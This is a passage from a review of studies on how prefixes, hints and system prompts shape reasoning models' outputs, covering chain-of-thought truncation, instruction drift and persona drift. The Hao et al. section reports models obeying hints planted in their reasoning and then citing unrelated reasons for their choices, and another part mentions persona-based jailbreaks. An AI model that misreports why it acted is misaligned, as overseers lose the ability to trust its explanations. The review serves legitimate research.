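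The samples are small, and Kou and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The percentages for "some" correspond to 26 sentences answered three times each, or 78 answers. Qwen3-8B gave 10 everyday readings after the intent sentence and 7 after the logic sentence. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the gaps in the other rows are larger.

Training was more effective than the opening sentence. After normal reasoning, a version of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained against literal readings chose the everyday reading of "some" 19.2% of the time and of "or" 21.2% of the time. By the same formula, these rates correspond to 65% and 55% of the loss.

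An instruction in the prompt about what to consider barely helped. On a separate set of sentences with "some" and "or", it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 1.2% to 3.5%. Taking the model's answer after 128 tokens of reasoning, before the model changed it, raised accuracy to 20.5%.

### Placing the sentence early or late

If a sentence's influence fades with distance, the sentence should have more influence when it is closer to the answer. Kou and colleagues designed their experiment so that the intent sentence could go either at the start of the reasoning or just before its end. They also preregistered four remedies for the literal shift: a sentence at the start, a check before the end and two kinds of further training. All four failed the tests the researchers had set for them during development, so moving the intervention to the end did not fix the shift.

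*Thinking Intervention* makes a more direct comparison by placing the sentence about being a helpful and honest assistant at the start, middle or end of R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning. With a safety reminder also in the prompt, the model refused about 70% of unsafe requests when the sentence came at the start and about 50% when it came later. In a second test, moving the sentence to the middle or end lowered the refusal rate by 10 to 20 percentage points.

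If the sentences affected the answer only through direct influence, which fades with distance, the later one should have had the larger effect. Under Xiang's power law with an exponent of 0.6, a sentence 20 tokens before the answer has about 16 times as much direct influence as one 2,000 tokens before it, since $100^{0.6} \approx 16$. The early sentence nevertheless had the larger effect, probably because it shaped the reasoning on which the model then based its answer.

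The researchers give a similar explanation, that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it runs. This explanation also fits the finding that "Okay" helps only near the start of a response.

The result may not apply to every late sentence, because a late sentence may need to prompt the model to reconsider the question before it can change the answer. A statement about being honest doesn't do this, unlike the "But wait" sentence that helped Yang and colleagues' models after some kinds of misleading text.

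### Hints that rule out an answer

Hints that directly concern the answer have the largest effects. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." For each request, they identified an item that models almost always include (Albert Einstein in this example) and inserted a hint into the model's reasoning to leave that item out.

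The hints gave either an extreme reason for leaving out the expected item, hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as a claim that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Each model answered every request 100 times under each condition. The table shows how often the expected item appeared and how often the model later acknowledged the hint as the reason for leaving it out.

| Model | Item appears, no hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Acknowledges extreme hint | Acknowledges plausible hint |
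|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Extreme hints reduced how often the item appeared by 73 to 92 points, and plausible hints by 56 to 93. The size of the effect in Qwen3-8B is less certain than the table suggests, because Hao and colleagues report an average drop of 86 points for plausible hints but also a median drop per request of 58, which is too low to be compatible with that average. A 58-point drop is still large, and the effect in the other two models doesn't depend on this median.

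The hint still worked when the researchers changed the list's length. In a smaller test with ten requests, extreme hints reduced how often the item appeared by 78 points in lists of three, 86 in lists of five and 70 in lists of eight.

These effects on the final answer are strong, but the task makes the hint easier to follow. The hint bans one name, and bans are the instructions that models are least likely to stop following. The requests also have no single correct answer, so no calculation can show that the hint is wrong. In a mathematics problem, the model could discover a planted error each time it checks its work.

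### What models report about the cause

To find out whether a model would report the hint's influence, Hao and colleagues asked it why it had left the item out. Most answers gave a reason other than the hint. In one case, a model said it had left out Einstein because he overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. The models acknowledged plausible hints more often than extreme ones, and Qwen3-235B did so most of the time.

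An automated judge counted an answer as an acknowledgement only if it gave the hint's reason and presented that reason as the model's own. This excluded vaguer admissions, so the true acknowledgement rates may be higher. Even so, a model's own account is not a reliable way to find out whether a prefix affected its answer.

The researchers also compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity during these explanations with patterns linked to flattery, malice and dishonesty. Flattery matched most closely, with a correlation of up to 0.56. However, that is the highest value across all the requested items, so it is weak evidence of how closely a typical explanation matches.

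In a small case study, the location of a hint changed how DeepSeek-R1 explained its answer. Hao and colleagues asked the model for the five most important American presidents and put the same extreme hint against Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt and the model's reasoning in turn. The model left Lincoln out every time. It explained that the user had asked for this when the hint was in the user's message, but in the other two cases it cited historical criteria that had nothing to do with the hint.

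In this example, the location affected who got the credit for the decision but not the decision itself. The system prompt had also told the model that its reasoning was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission, which may have encouraged the model not to disclose the hint.

### Whether models notice the insertion

A prefix in the reasoning might lose its effect if the model realised that somebody else had written it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models could detect changes to their reasoning on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They altered half of the chains of thought and asked the models which ones had changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

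When the researchers warned the models that somebody might have edited their reasoning, the models' accuracy at spotting changes was usually only a little above 50%, and often not reliably above it. This was true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without a warning, accuracy was no better than chance. The models were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so they don't seem to recognise their own style.

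Napa and colleagues then told the models the kind of change and asked where it was. On general knowledge questions, the models found an inserted irrelevant step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but they almost never found a paraphrased or missing step. In a related test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step.

These results are compatible with those of von Recum and colleagues, whose models often rejected a Wikipedia paragraph in the middle of their reasoning. To recover, a model only needs to recognise that the paragraph is off topic; it doesn't need to suspect that someone put it there. A short instruction that fits the task is neither off topic nor obviously foreign, which helps explain why models follow it so readily.

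Napa and colleagues couldn't test the strongest proprietary models, which may be better at noticing changes.

### One insertion or several

The results in *Thinking Intervention* suggest that repeating a reminder can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the task. On prompts with checkable requirements, a reminder in both places was only 0.7 points better than one in the reasoning alone. On stray instructions, using both reminders gained 18.2 points, which equalled the sum of their separate gains. The second reminder also had a large effect on length.

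Both reminders came before the model had written anything, however, so this doesn't test reminders spread through a long chain. A simple calculation shows when spacing should matter. Suppose that a model following an instruction has a probability $\varepsilon$ of dropping it at each token and never returns to it without help. A reminder every $m$ tokens brings back a fraction $r$ of the runs that have dropped it. In the long run, the share of runs still following the instruction just before each reminder is

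$$c = \frac{qr}{1-q(1-r)}, \qquad q = (1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where $q$ is the share that would survive from one reminder to the next. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a single instruction at the start survives in 61% of runs after 500 tokens but in only 0.7% after 5,000. With a reminder every 500 tokens, the share settles at 61% if every reminder works, at 44% if half of them do and at 13% if one in ten does.

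Repetition is therefore most useful when the reasoning is long and late reminders still work. The weaker effect of late sentences on safety suggests that $r$ may be well below 1, at least for general statements about character. Reminders in long conversations have an advantage because the model begins a new response after each user message.

In the one comparison available, a more elaborate intervention did not consistently do better than the single opening sentence. *Thinking Intervention* used a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to monitor R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning and rewrite it to make it safer. On one safety test, this worked better than the single sentence only when the prompt contained no safety instructions. On the other, the single sentence did better with every prompt, by less than three points.

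## Studies that cut natural reasoning short and sample new continuations

To find out how early a chain of thought determines the outcome, researchers let a model reason without planted errors or hints, cut the text at a given fraction of its length, and generate many endings from that point. If nearly all the endings generated from the first 20% of the text agree, the remaining 80% rarely changes the outcome.

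### Answering at once or reasoning further

After cutting a model's reasoning short, researchers can either force an answer or let the model continue reasoning and see what answer it reaches. Kou and colleagues forced an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this after every step, by adding the marker that ends the reasoning and the first words of an answer.

Forcing an answer at the cut and sampling continuations from it can give different results. Halfway through a long multiplication, a model can't yet state the product, but almost every continuation may reach it. A model may also give the right answer when forced to answer early and later abandon it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore assesses separately whether a model can already produce the correct answer and whether it has committed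 to it. The study also excluded forced replies where the model kept calculating, since these don't show what it could answer at the cut.

### A decision with two outcomes

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether a model goes along with a request or declines it. They used four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each prompt, they sampled eight chains of thought, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. If a fraction $q$ of the eight responses decline, the disagreement among them is

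$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. At the 20% cut, the average of $V$ was already below 0.2 in every model, and it fell further at later cuts. Coin flips would give 0.875.

The average would be 0.2 if every cut chain led to its more common outcome about 94% of the time, but also if a little over a fifth of the chains had a 50% chance of either outcome and the rest were certain. A low average can therefore hide some undecided cases.

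In 15% to 34% of the chains, sentences leaning towards one outcome gave way to sentences leaning towards the other. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final responses before and after each of these swings. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to how often each outcome occurred, mostly because one outcome was already almost certain.

Much of the decision seems to be made before the reasoning begins. A simple classifier applied to the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random case with one outcome above a random case with the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The word at that position was far less informative, which means the signal came from the prompt. With reasoning switched off, the most common outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts.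 For most of these prompts, the first fifth of the reasoning may therefore reveal a decision without having caused it.

### Where a chain commits to an answer

Problems that require calculation leave more for the reasoning to do. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence in three open models, on mathematics, logic and science questions. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

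$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens in that model, depending on the dataset, and after 13% to 23% in a Gemma model. Past the boundary, the models often kept rechecking their work without changing the answer.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text on each side of the boundary matters by changing a share of the numbers, each by up to 5, in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

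| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Part of this difference comes from the design. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only damaged text to answer from, whereas when they changed the later numbers, it still had the intact solution. A fairer test would damage the early part and let the model continue, since models often recover from planted errors when they can keep reasoning. The later text also affects the answers, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of them.

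The selection of chains also makes a sharp boundary more likely. The researchers dropped chains if the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or if the reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This usefully removes problems that didn't require reasoning, but it ensures that every remaining chain has a large rise in confidence somewhere.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same gpt-oss-20b settled more gradually. The model had to collect a key and open a door in a small maze drawn in text. The researchers forced it to choose among four moves at up to 80 points in each reasoning chain. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the chain. Even when the move it eventually made had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again.

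The first reasoning step alone rarely determines the answer to a calculation. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen2.5 models after one step on GSM8K. The models could already give the right answer to fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

### Whether the content of the reasoning matters

Longer reasoning could improve an answer just by giving the model more tokens to process, whatever they contain. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested this with five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length and made the model answer from there. They then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. The table compares accuracy with the full-length text to accuracy with no reasoning.

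| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on the reasoning being about the question and in the right order. Accuracy rose fairly steadily along the chain, with the steepest gains usually after the 60% mark. Single chains could still commit to an answer suddenly, because an average over many chains that each jump at a different point also rises smoothly.

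### When a stronger model takes over a wrong start

Ballon and colleagues also gave a stronger model partial reasoning from a weaker model that answered wrongly when forced to answer at that point. The stronger model either answered at once or reasoned further. The table gives the range across pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Result for the stronger model | After 20% of the weaker model's reasoning | After 80% |
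|---|---|---|
| Correct, answering at once | 21–34% | 16–25% |
| Correct, after reasoning further | 43–68% | 26–50% |
| Same wrong answer, answering at once | 28–51% | 50–66% |
| Same wrong answer, after reasoning further | 15–33% | 30–57% |

The stronger model did best when it took over early and could continue reasoning. When it took over late, it often kept the weaker model's answer, even after further reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, it was about as accurate as random guessing among four options.

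The decline in the stronger model's performance when it is given 80% of the weaker model's reasoning instead of 20% overstates the effect of the extra text. The questions the weaker model still gets wrong after 80% of its reasoning are probably harder than those it gets wrong after 20%, because it will have corrected some of the easier ones in between. Neither condition shows how the stronger model would have done on the same questions without the weaker model's reasoning, and it might have chosen some of the same wrong options.

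### Late reasoning can still change the answer

On hard problems, a chain's final answer can still change late in the reasoning. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut chains from five models at 75% of their length and had the models complete them again. Across four sets of competition and olympiad problems, correct answers recurred in 45% to 96% of cases and wrong answers in 14% to 62%. When the original answer was wrong, the new completion often reached a different answer, though not always the right one.

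When a continuation repeats the original answer, the first 75% of the chain isn't necessarily the cause, because a model that usually solves a problem would often reach the correct answer from a fresh start too. On a set of olympiad science problems, gpt-oss-120b solved about 34% in a single attempt. When it continued from the first three quarters of a correct chain, it reached the correct answer 66% of the time. The two figures cover slightly different sets of problems, but they suggest that the earlier text helped a great deal without settling the answer in many cases.

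### Using common openings to save computation

A standard way to improve accuracy is to sample many chains and take the most common answer. Jindal, Akuthota and colleagues (2026), in *The Path of Least Resistance*, made this cheaper by generating only the first 256 tokens of each chain, grouping the openings by their words, and completing only the largest group. If there are $N$ openings of length $\ell_p$, and the method completes $K$ of them to a length of $\ell_f$, the share of tokens saved is

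$$\eta = 1 - \frac{N\ell_p + K(\ell_f - \ell_p)}{N\ell_f}$$

On GPQA Diamond, QwQ-32B completed about 22 of 51 chains on average. This saved 54% of the tokens, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 70.2%. Across models and tasks, token savings were typically 40% to 60%, usually with little change in accuracy.

This doesn't show that the opening determines the answer, because ordinary voting also needs few chains. QwQ-32B still scored 67.9% with 11 ungrouped chains instead of 51. The groups were also only weakly related to correctness, with a normalised mutual information of at most 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

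On AIME 2025, completing only the most common kind of opening lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy. The model scored 76.7% with 51 ordinary chains and 74.7% with 11, but 66.7% when it sampled 51 openings and completed only the largest group. The drop from 76.7% is three of 30 problems, so it could be partly chance. It could also mean that less common openings sometimes lead to the answer on hard problems.

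### One decision's reasoning after another decision's prompt

In ordinary use, a prompt and the reasoning after it support the same answer, so it is hard to tell which one determines it. Okcu and colleagues separated the two by combining the prompt from one decision in their maze with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They tested 396 of these mismatched pairs, using about the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning, and made the model choose a move immediately afterward.

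At all three lengths, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the actual prompt. Telling the model to ignore the transplanted reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

This is strong evidence that the text of the reasoning affects the choice, because the prompt favoured a different move. But the maze always had the same layout, so any two prompts differed only in details such as where the player stood and whether it held the key. Models also spend much of their early reasoning restating the maze, so the transplanted text may just have replaced the correct position with a wrong one. The model could not reason further, so it had no chance to notice the mismatch.

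Transplanting just a tenth of another decision's reasoning gave that decision's move a probability of 0.60 or more. This is surprising because in ordinary chains, the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the pairs may have come from decisions where the model favored one move unusually strongly early on.

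### Prediction without causation

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reported that a classifier could predict from the hidden states at the first few reasoning tokens whether a model would solve a problem. Those hidden states also contain information about the question, so its difficulty could explain the result, as it partly did with Liao and colleagues' first steps. The result therefore doesn't show that the outcome depends on how the reasoning begins.

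Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with equally many attempts at each. A classifier that only recognises the problem gives every attempt at the easy one a higher score. In 81% of random pairs of one success and one failure, the success comes from the easy problem and the failure from the hard one, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In another 18%, both come from the same problem and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the classifier can't distinguish a good attempt at a problem from a bad one.

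Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in real data. Bulut used only the results of other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct, and reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut then closely reconstructed the earlier study's method for R1-Qwen-7B, using a public collection with 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. After four tokens, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but 0.496, no better than chance, when it compared only attempts at the same problem.

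The first four tokens thus barely predicted, on average, which attempts would succeed. Changing them could still have an effect, as changing the first word did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which included R1-Qwen-7B. If a model almost always begins a given problem in the same way, its natural openings vary too little to predict success.

The exceptions in Bulut's data support this explanation. Separate classifiers for each problem detected a strong early signal in three of the 22 problems with enough failures to study. In two of those three, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered with little or no reasoning. These failures resemble those that follow a short-style opening such as "To".

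### Designs that separate the two

Sampling several chains for the same question provides a natural experiment. The model and the question are identical in every chain, so the openings differ only because of the random draws of tokens. Let $q$ be the probability of an outcome after a particular opening, and $\bar q$ its average over the openings the model writes for that question. Then

$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \operatorname{mean}\big[q(1-q)\big] + \operatorname{Var}(q)$$

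The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome given only the question. The mean on the right is the uncertainty that remains after the opening, and the variance is the uncertainty that the opening removes.

Ri and colleagues' measure of disagreement, $V$, covers only the uncertainty that remains after the cut. Suppose a model declines one request in every response from all eight chains, and declines another in every response from four chains but in none from the other four. Responses from the same chain always agree, so $V$ is zero for both requests, even though the openings made no difference to the first request and determined whether the model declined the second. Their design, with eight chains per prompt, would also allow an estimate of the variance between openings.

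Another design compares continuing a chain with starting again. Bulut did this with two small models on 89 mathematics problems, making 178 combinations. The advantage of continuing from token $t$ is

$$\text{adv}(t) = \hat p(t;B) - \hat R(t+B)$$

where $\hat p$ is the success rate with $B$ further tokens of reasoning, and $\hat R$ is the success rate of fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens. Without this comparison, a chain can seem to reach a breakthrough merely because the rest of the solution now fits within the limit.

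Continuing beat restarting in all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. All nine chains had gone well up to the last cut, which favours continuing. In 11 of 13 such chains, including the nine, fresh attempts with a larger budget also succeeded at least three times out of four, so the earlier reasoning had mostly saved tokens. By Bulut's criteria, only one of the 178 combinations depended on the particular text already written.

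That count leaves out problems the model could already solve from the first 16 tokens or fewer. In four of those combinations, continuing from such a short opening also beat a fresh start by at least 50 points. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since there were only four attempts per condition, but these are the cases where a few opening tokens could have caused the improvement.

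## Instructions and personas over long conversations

A system prompt such as "Always reply in French" should affect every reply, however long the conversation lasts. Researchers call it drift when a model gradually stops following such an instruction or keeping to a persona. Long conversations show whether a prefix still works after thousands of tokens, but unlike a chain of thought, they include text the model didn't write.

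### Two chatbots in conversation

Later studies of drift often cite an experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts and paired each with a test question and a short program that scored the reply from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

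Two copies of the same chatbot, usually with different system prompts, then talked to each other for eight rounds. To test a chatbot at round 5, for example, the researchers went back to that point, replaced its partner's message with the test question and generated a new reply. The test therefore didn't affect the rest of the conversation.

In a test of 200 conversations, Llama-2-70B-chat followed its system prompt less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen and which could only have influenced it through the partner's messages.

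Both speakers were models, so no human could correct any drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever behaviour its training reinforced most. Drift may therefore differ in conversations with people.

### Attention to the system prompt

To find out why the instructions faded, Li and colleagues tracked how much of one head's attention went to the system prompt in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If attention were uniform, the share would have declined smoothly, as in the 1/t argument, regardless of who wrote the text.

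Li and colleagues explain this pattern with a geometric model. In the model, the system prompt's tokens lie in a narrow cone within the space of possible representations. The chatbot's own tokens stay close to that cone, but the user's tokens can fall outside it and widen it. If the user's tokens point in random directions, the cone fills the whole space with probability at least $1-\eta$ once their number $n$ satisfies

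$$n \ge 4D + 2\log\frac{1}{\eta}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Llama-2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times the 4,096 that the model can read. Real messages aren't random either, so the result illustrates a possible mechanism but can't explain a loss within eight rounds.

Li and colleagues note that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together. Xiang also found that a prompt's trace fades even within one uninterrupted passage.

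In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) combined attention to the prompt with two other internal signals to detect when a model's output is deteriorating. Their index identified highly repetitive text with an AUROC of about 0.98, but attention alone scored 0.31, worse than guessing. They limited responses to 120 tokens and ran most tests on OPT-2.7B, an old and small model. They state that the index isn't a general measure of instruction drift, so the study provides little evidence about whether instructions fade over long texts.

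### Rules in newer models

Much newer models also break rules within a few turns of receiving them. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), GPT-5.4 was given the rule "Never recommend any product priced above $50" at turn 9 and recommended $349 headphones at turn 17. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told at turn 8 to answer only with a numbered list of three items, added a remark outside the list at turn 14. These cases were chosen to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

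Models follow some rules for much longer than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 had to avoid bullet points and include an incident number in its replies. Between turns 5 and 16, its compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 73% to 33%, while its compliance with the incident-number rule stayed at 100%. Of the four models with data on individual rules, all but Gemma 4 31B showed this difference between bans and requirements.

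These conversations included about 10,000 tokens of structured technical text. The researchers replaced this text with padding of the same length to separate the effect of its content from that of its length. In the two models they tested this way, the content accounted for 62% to 100% of the decline, so a count of tokens or turns would not have predicted the drift well.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* tested single responses, which may explain why its models almost always obeyed bans on commas or particular words, while the bullet-point ban faded over many turns. In a long conversation, a required incident number appears in every reply, so the model can copy it from the previous one. A ban provides no such text to copy, and once the model has used bullet points, its own replies become examples of the forbidden format. Compliance was only 73% by turn 5, so many conversations probably already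 contained such examples.

### Drift away from the trained assistant

A chatbot has a default persona even without a system prompt, because its developers train it to act as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models move from this default. The study, which has several authors from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, builds on earlier work on persona vectors. These are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits.

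Lu and colleagues had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. The assistant axis is the direction from the average across these roles to the model's activity as the default assistant. A model's position along this axis measures how closely its current activity resembles the default assistant's.

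Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept them close to the default, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

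The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position. However, they pooled messages from all four subjects. A message about grief also shows that the whole conversation is therapy-like, so the high percentages may partly reflect the effect of earlier messages.

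In a separate test, Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. Models that were further from the default along this axis after the first turn tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the default.

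To limit drift, Lu and colleagues applied a correction to each token's hidden state $h$ in several layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the assistant axis and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along it. If the position falls below the threshold $\tau$, the correction raises it to $\tau$, and otherwise it does nothing. This reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on capability tests. Because the correction acts at every token, its effect can't fade the way the effect of a sentence at the start can.

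The models in the 15-turn conversations had no system prompt, so they were drifting from trained behaviour. Behaviour that comes only from a prefix may fade more easily, since no training reinforces it.

A model's persona may be less stable in long coding conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on a real coding session of 1,242 turns, asking 25 questions at each of 12 points in the session. A judge scored how much each answer sounded like the normal assistant, from 0 to 3. The drift gap, averaged over the 12 points, ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 depending on the model. Some models drifted noticeably and others hardly at all.

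### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. In one task, models rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points of 100 to 200 words over eight turns, while the user asked for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

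The researchers measured drift as $D_t$, the difference at turn $t$ between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

If $b$ is negative, high values of $D_t$ tend to be followed by a fall. The predicted change is zero when $D_t = -a/b$, which the paper calls the equilibrium. The paper reports a negative $b$ in every case and interprets it as a force that pulls the model back.

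However, random variation around a constant level also produces a negative $b$. Suppose $D_t = \mu + e_t$, where $\mu$ is constant and the errors $e_t$ are independent with equal variance. The slope is then

$$b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e_{t+1}-e_t,\ e_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(e_t)} = -1$$

and the line explains half of the variance in the changes. For GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96 and −1.05, and each line explained 49% of the variance. These are almost exactly the values that pure noise would give.

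For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope $b$ was −2.44. Under the fitted equation, each turn would multiply the distance from the equilibrium by $1+b$, or −1.44, so the model would swing back and forth around the equilibrium by growing amounts.

Divergence didn't grow steadily over these short conversations. Models may still have stopped following particular instructions, because a model's vocabulary and style can differ from GPT-4.1's from the first turn, and these differences may hide a smaller change in whether it follows a rule. It is still unknown whether drift levels off over hundreds of turns.

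### How much reminders help

Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations. This reduced average divergence by 6–12% across three models. A judge's scores for how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

The size of this benefit is uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives scores above 4 even without reminders, and the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. In some conversations, drift resumed after a reminder.

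Li and colleagues compared reminders, which repeat the system prompt before some of the user's messages, with split-softmax, which changes the model's attention directly. Split-softmax raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

Both methods reduced drift in 16-turn conversations with Llama-2-70B-chat, but stronger versions also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. When the two methods lowered that score by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. This suggests that repetition is most useful when the original prompt is far away, although the comparison used only five system prompts.

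### Instructions and the length of the reasoning

A similar problem can arise within one response, if a model reasons for so long that it neglects an instruction in the prompt. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this with MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added requirements, such as a word limit or a closing phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models met all the requirements on only 50.7% of the problems.

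Fu and colleagues found that compliance with instructions fell as the reasoning got longer in the three models they examined more closely. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, they made R1-Qwen-1.5B reason for longer by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. On GSM8K problems, the share of requirements it met fell steadily as the number of extensions rose from two to eight.

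They also trained this model further with different limits on response length. It met all requirements on 19.0% of the problems with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, and on 14.3% with a limit of about 8,000. The trend is weak, because the difference is 20 problems and the two limits in between gave nearly equal results.

Repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning improved compliance but made the answers less accurate:

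| Model | All requirements met | With repetition | Correct answers | With repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 21.7% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.8% |

A late reminder worked well here, unlike the late safety sentence in *Thinking Intervention*. A word limit or closing phrase affects only how the model writes its answer, so the model can still apply the requirement after it finishes reasoning.

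Other evidence suggests that longer reasoning doesn't always hurt instruction-following. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured how much reasoning improved or worsened instruction-following compared with answering directly. For most models, this effect was almost uncorrelated with the length of the reasoning. The correlations for three Claude models and DeepSeek-V3 were between −0.07 and 0.09. These results may differ from MathIF's because the prompts were more general and several of the models weren't trained to reason at length.

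Averages can also hide opposite effects. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) warns that compliance with some requirements can fall even when the overall score doesn't.

Some instructions fail from the start rather than fading over time. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as which language or format to use. The models followed 15.6% of these instructions on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the answer. No model ever wrote its reasoning entirely in capital letters or in JSON when asked to.

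In contrast, DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language. Once a model starts writing in capital letters, the text so far should lead it to continue, as happens with a language. The models' complete failure to use capitals therefore suggests that they never began to follow that instruction.

Kwon and colleagues also told the models when their reasoning had broken the instruction and let them try again. Compliance rose in every model but stayed below 45%. Part of the gain came from models reasoning less on the second attempt, which made it easier to stay within a word limit.

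### How earlier conversation changes later reasoning

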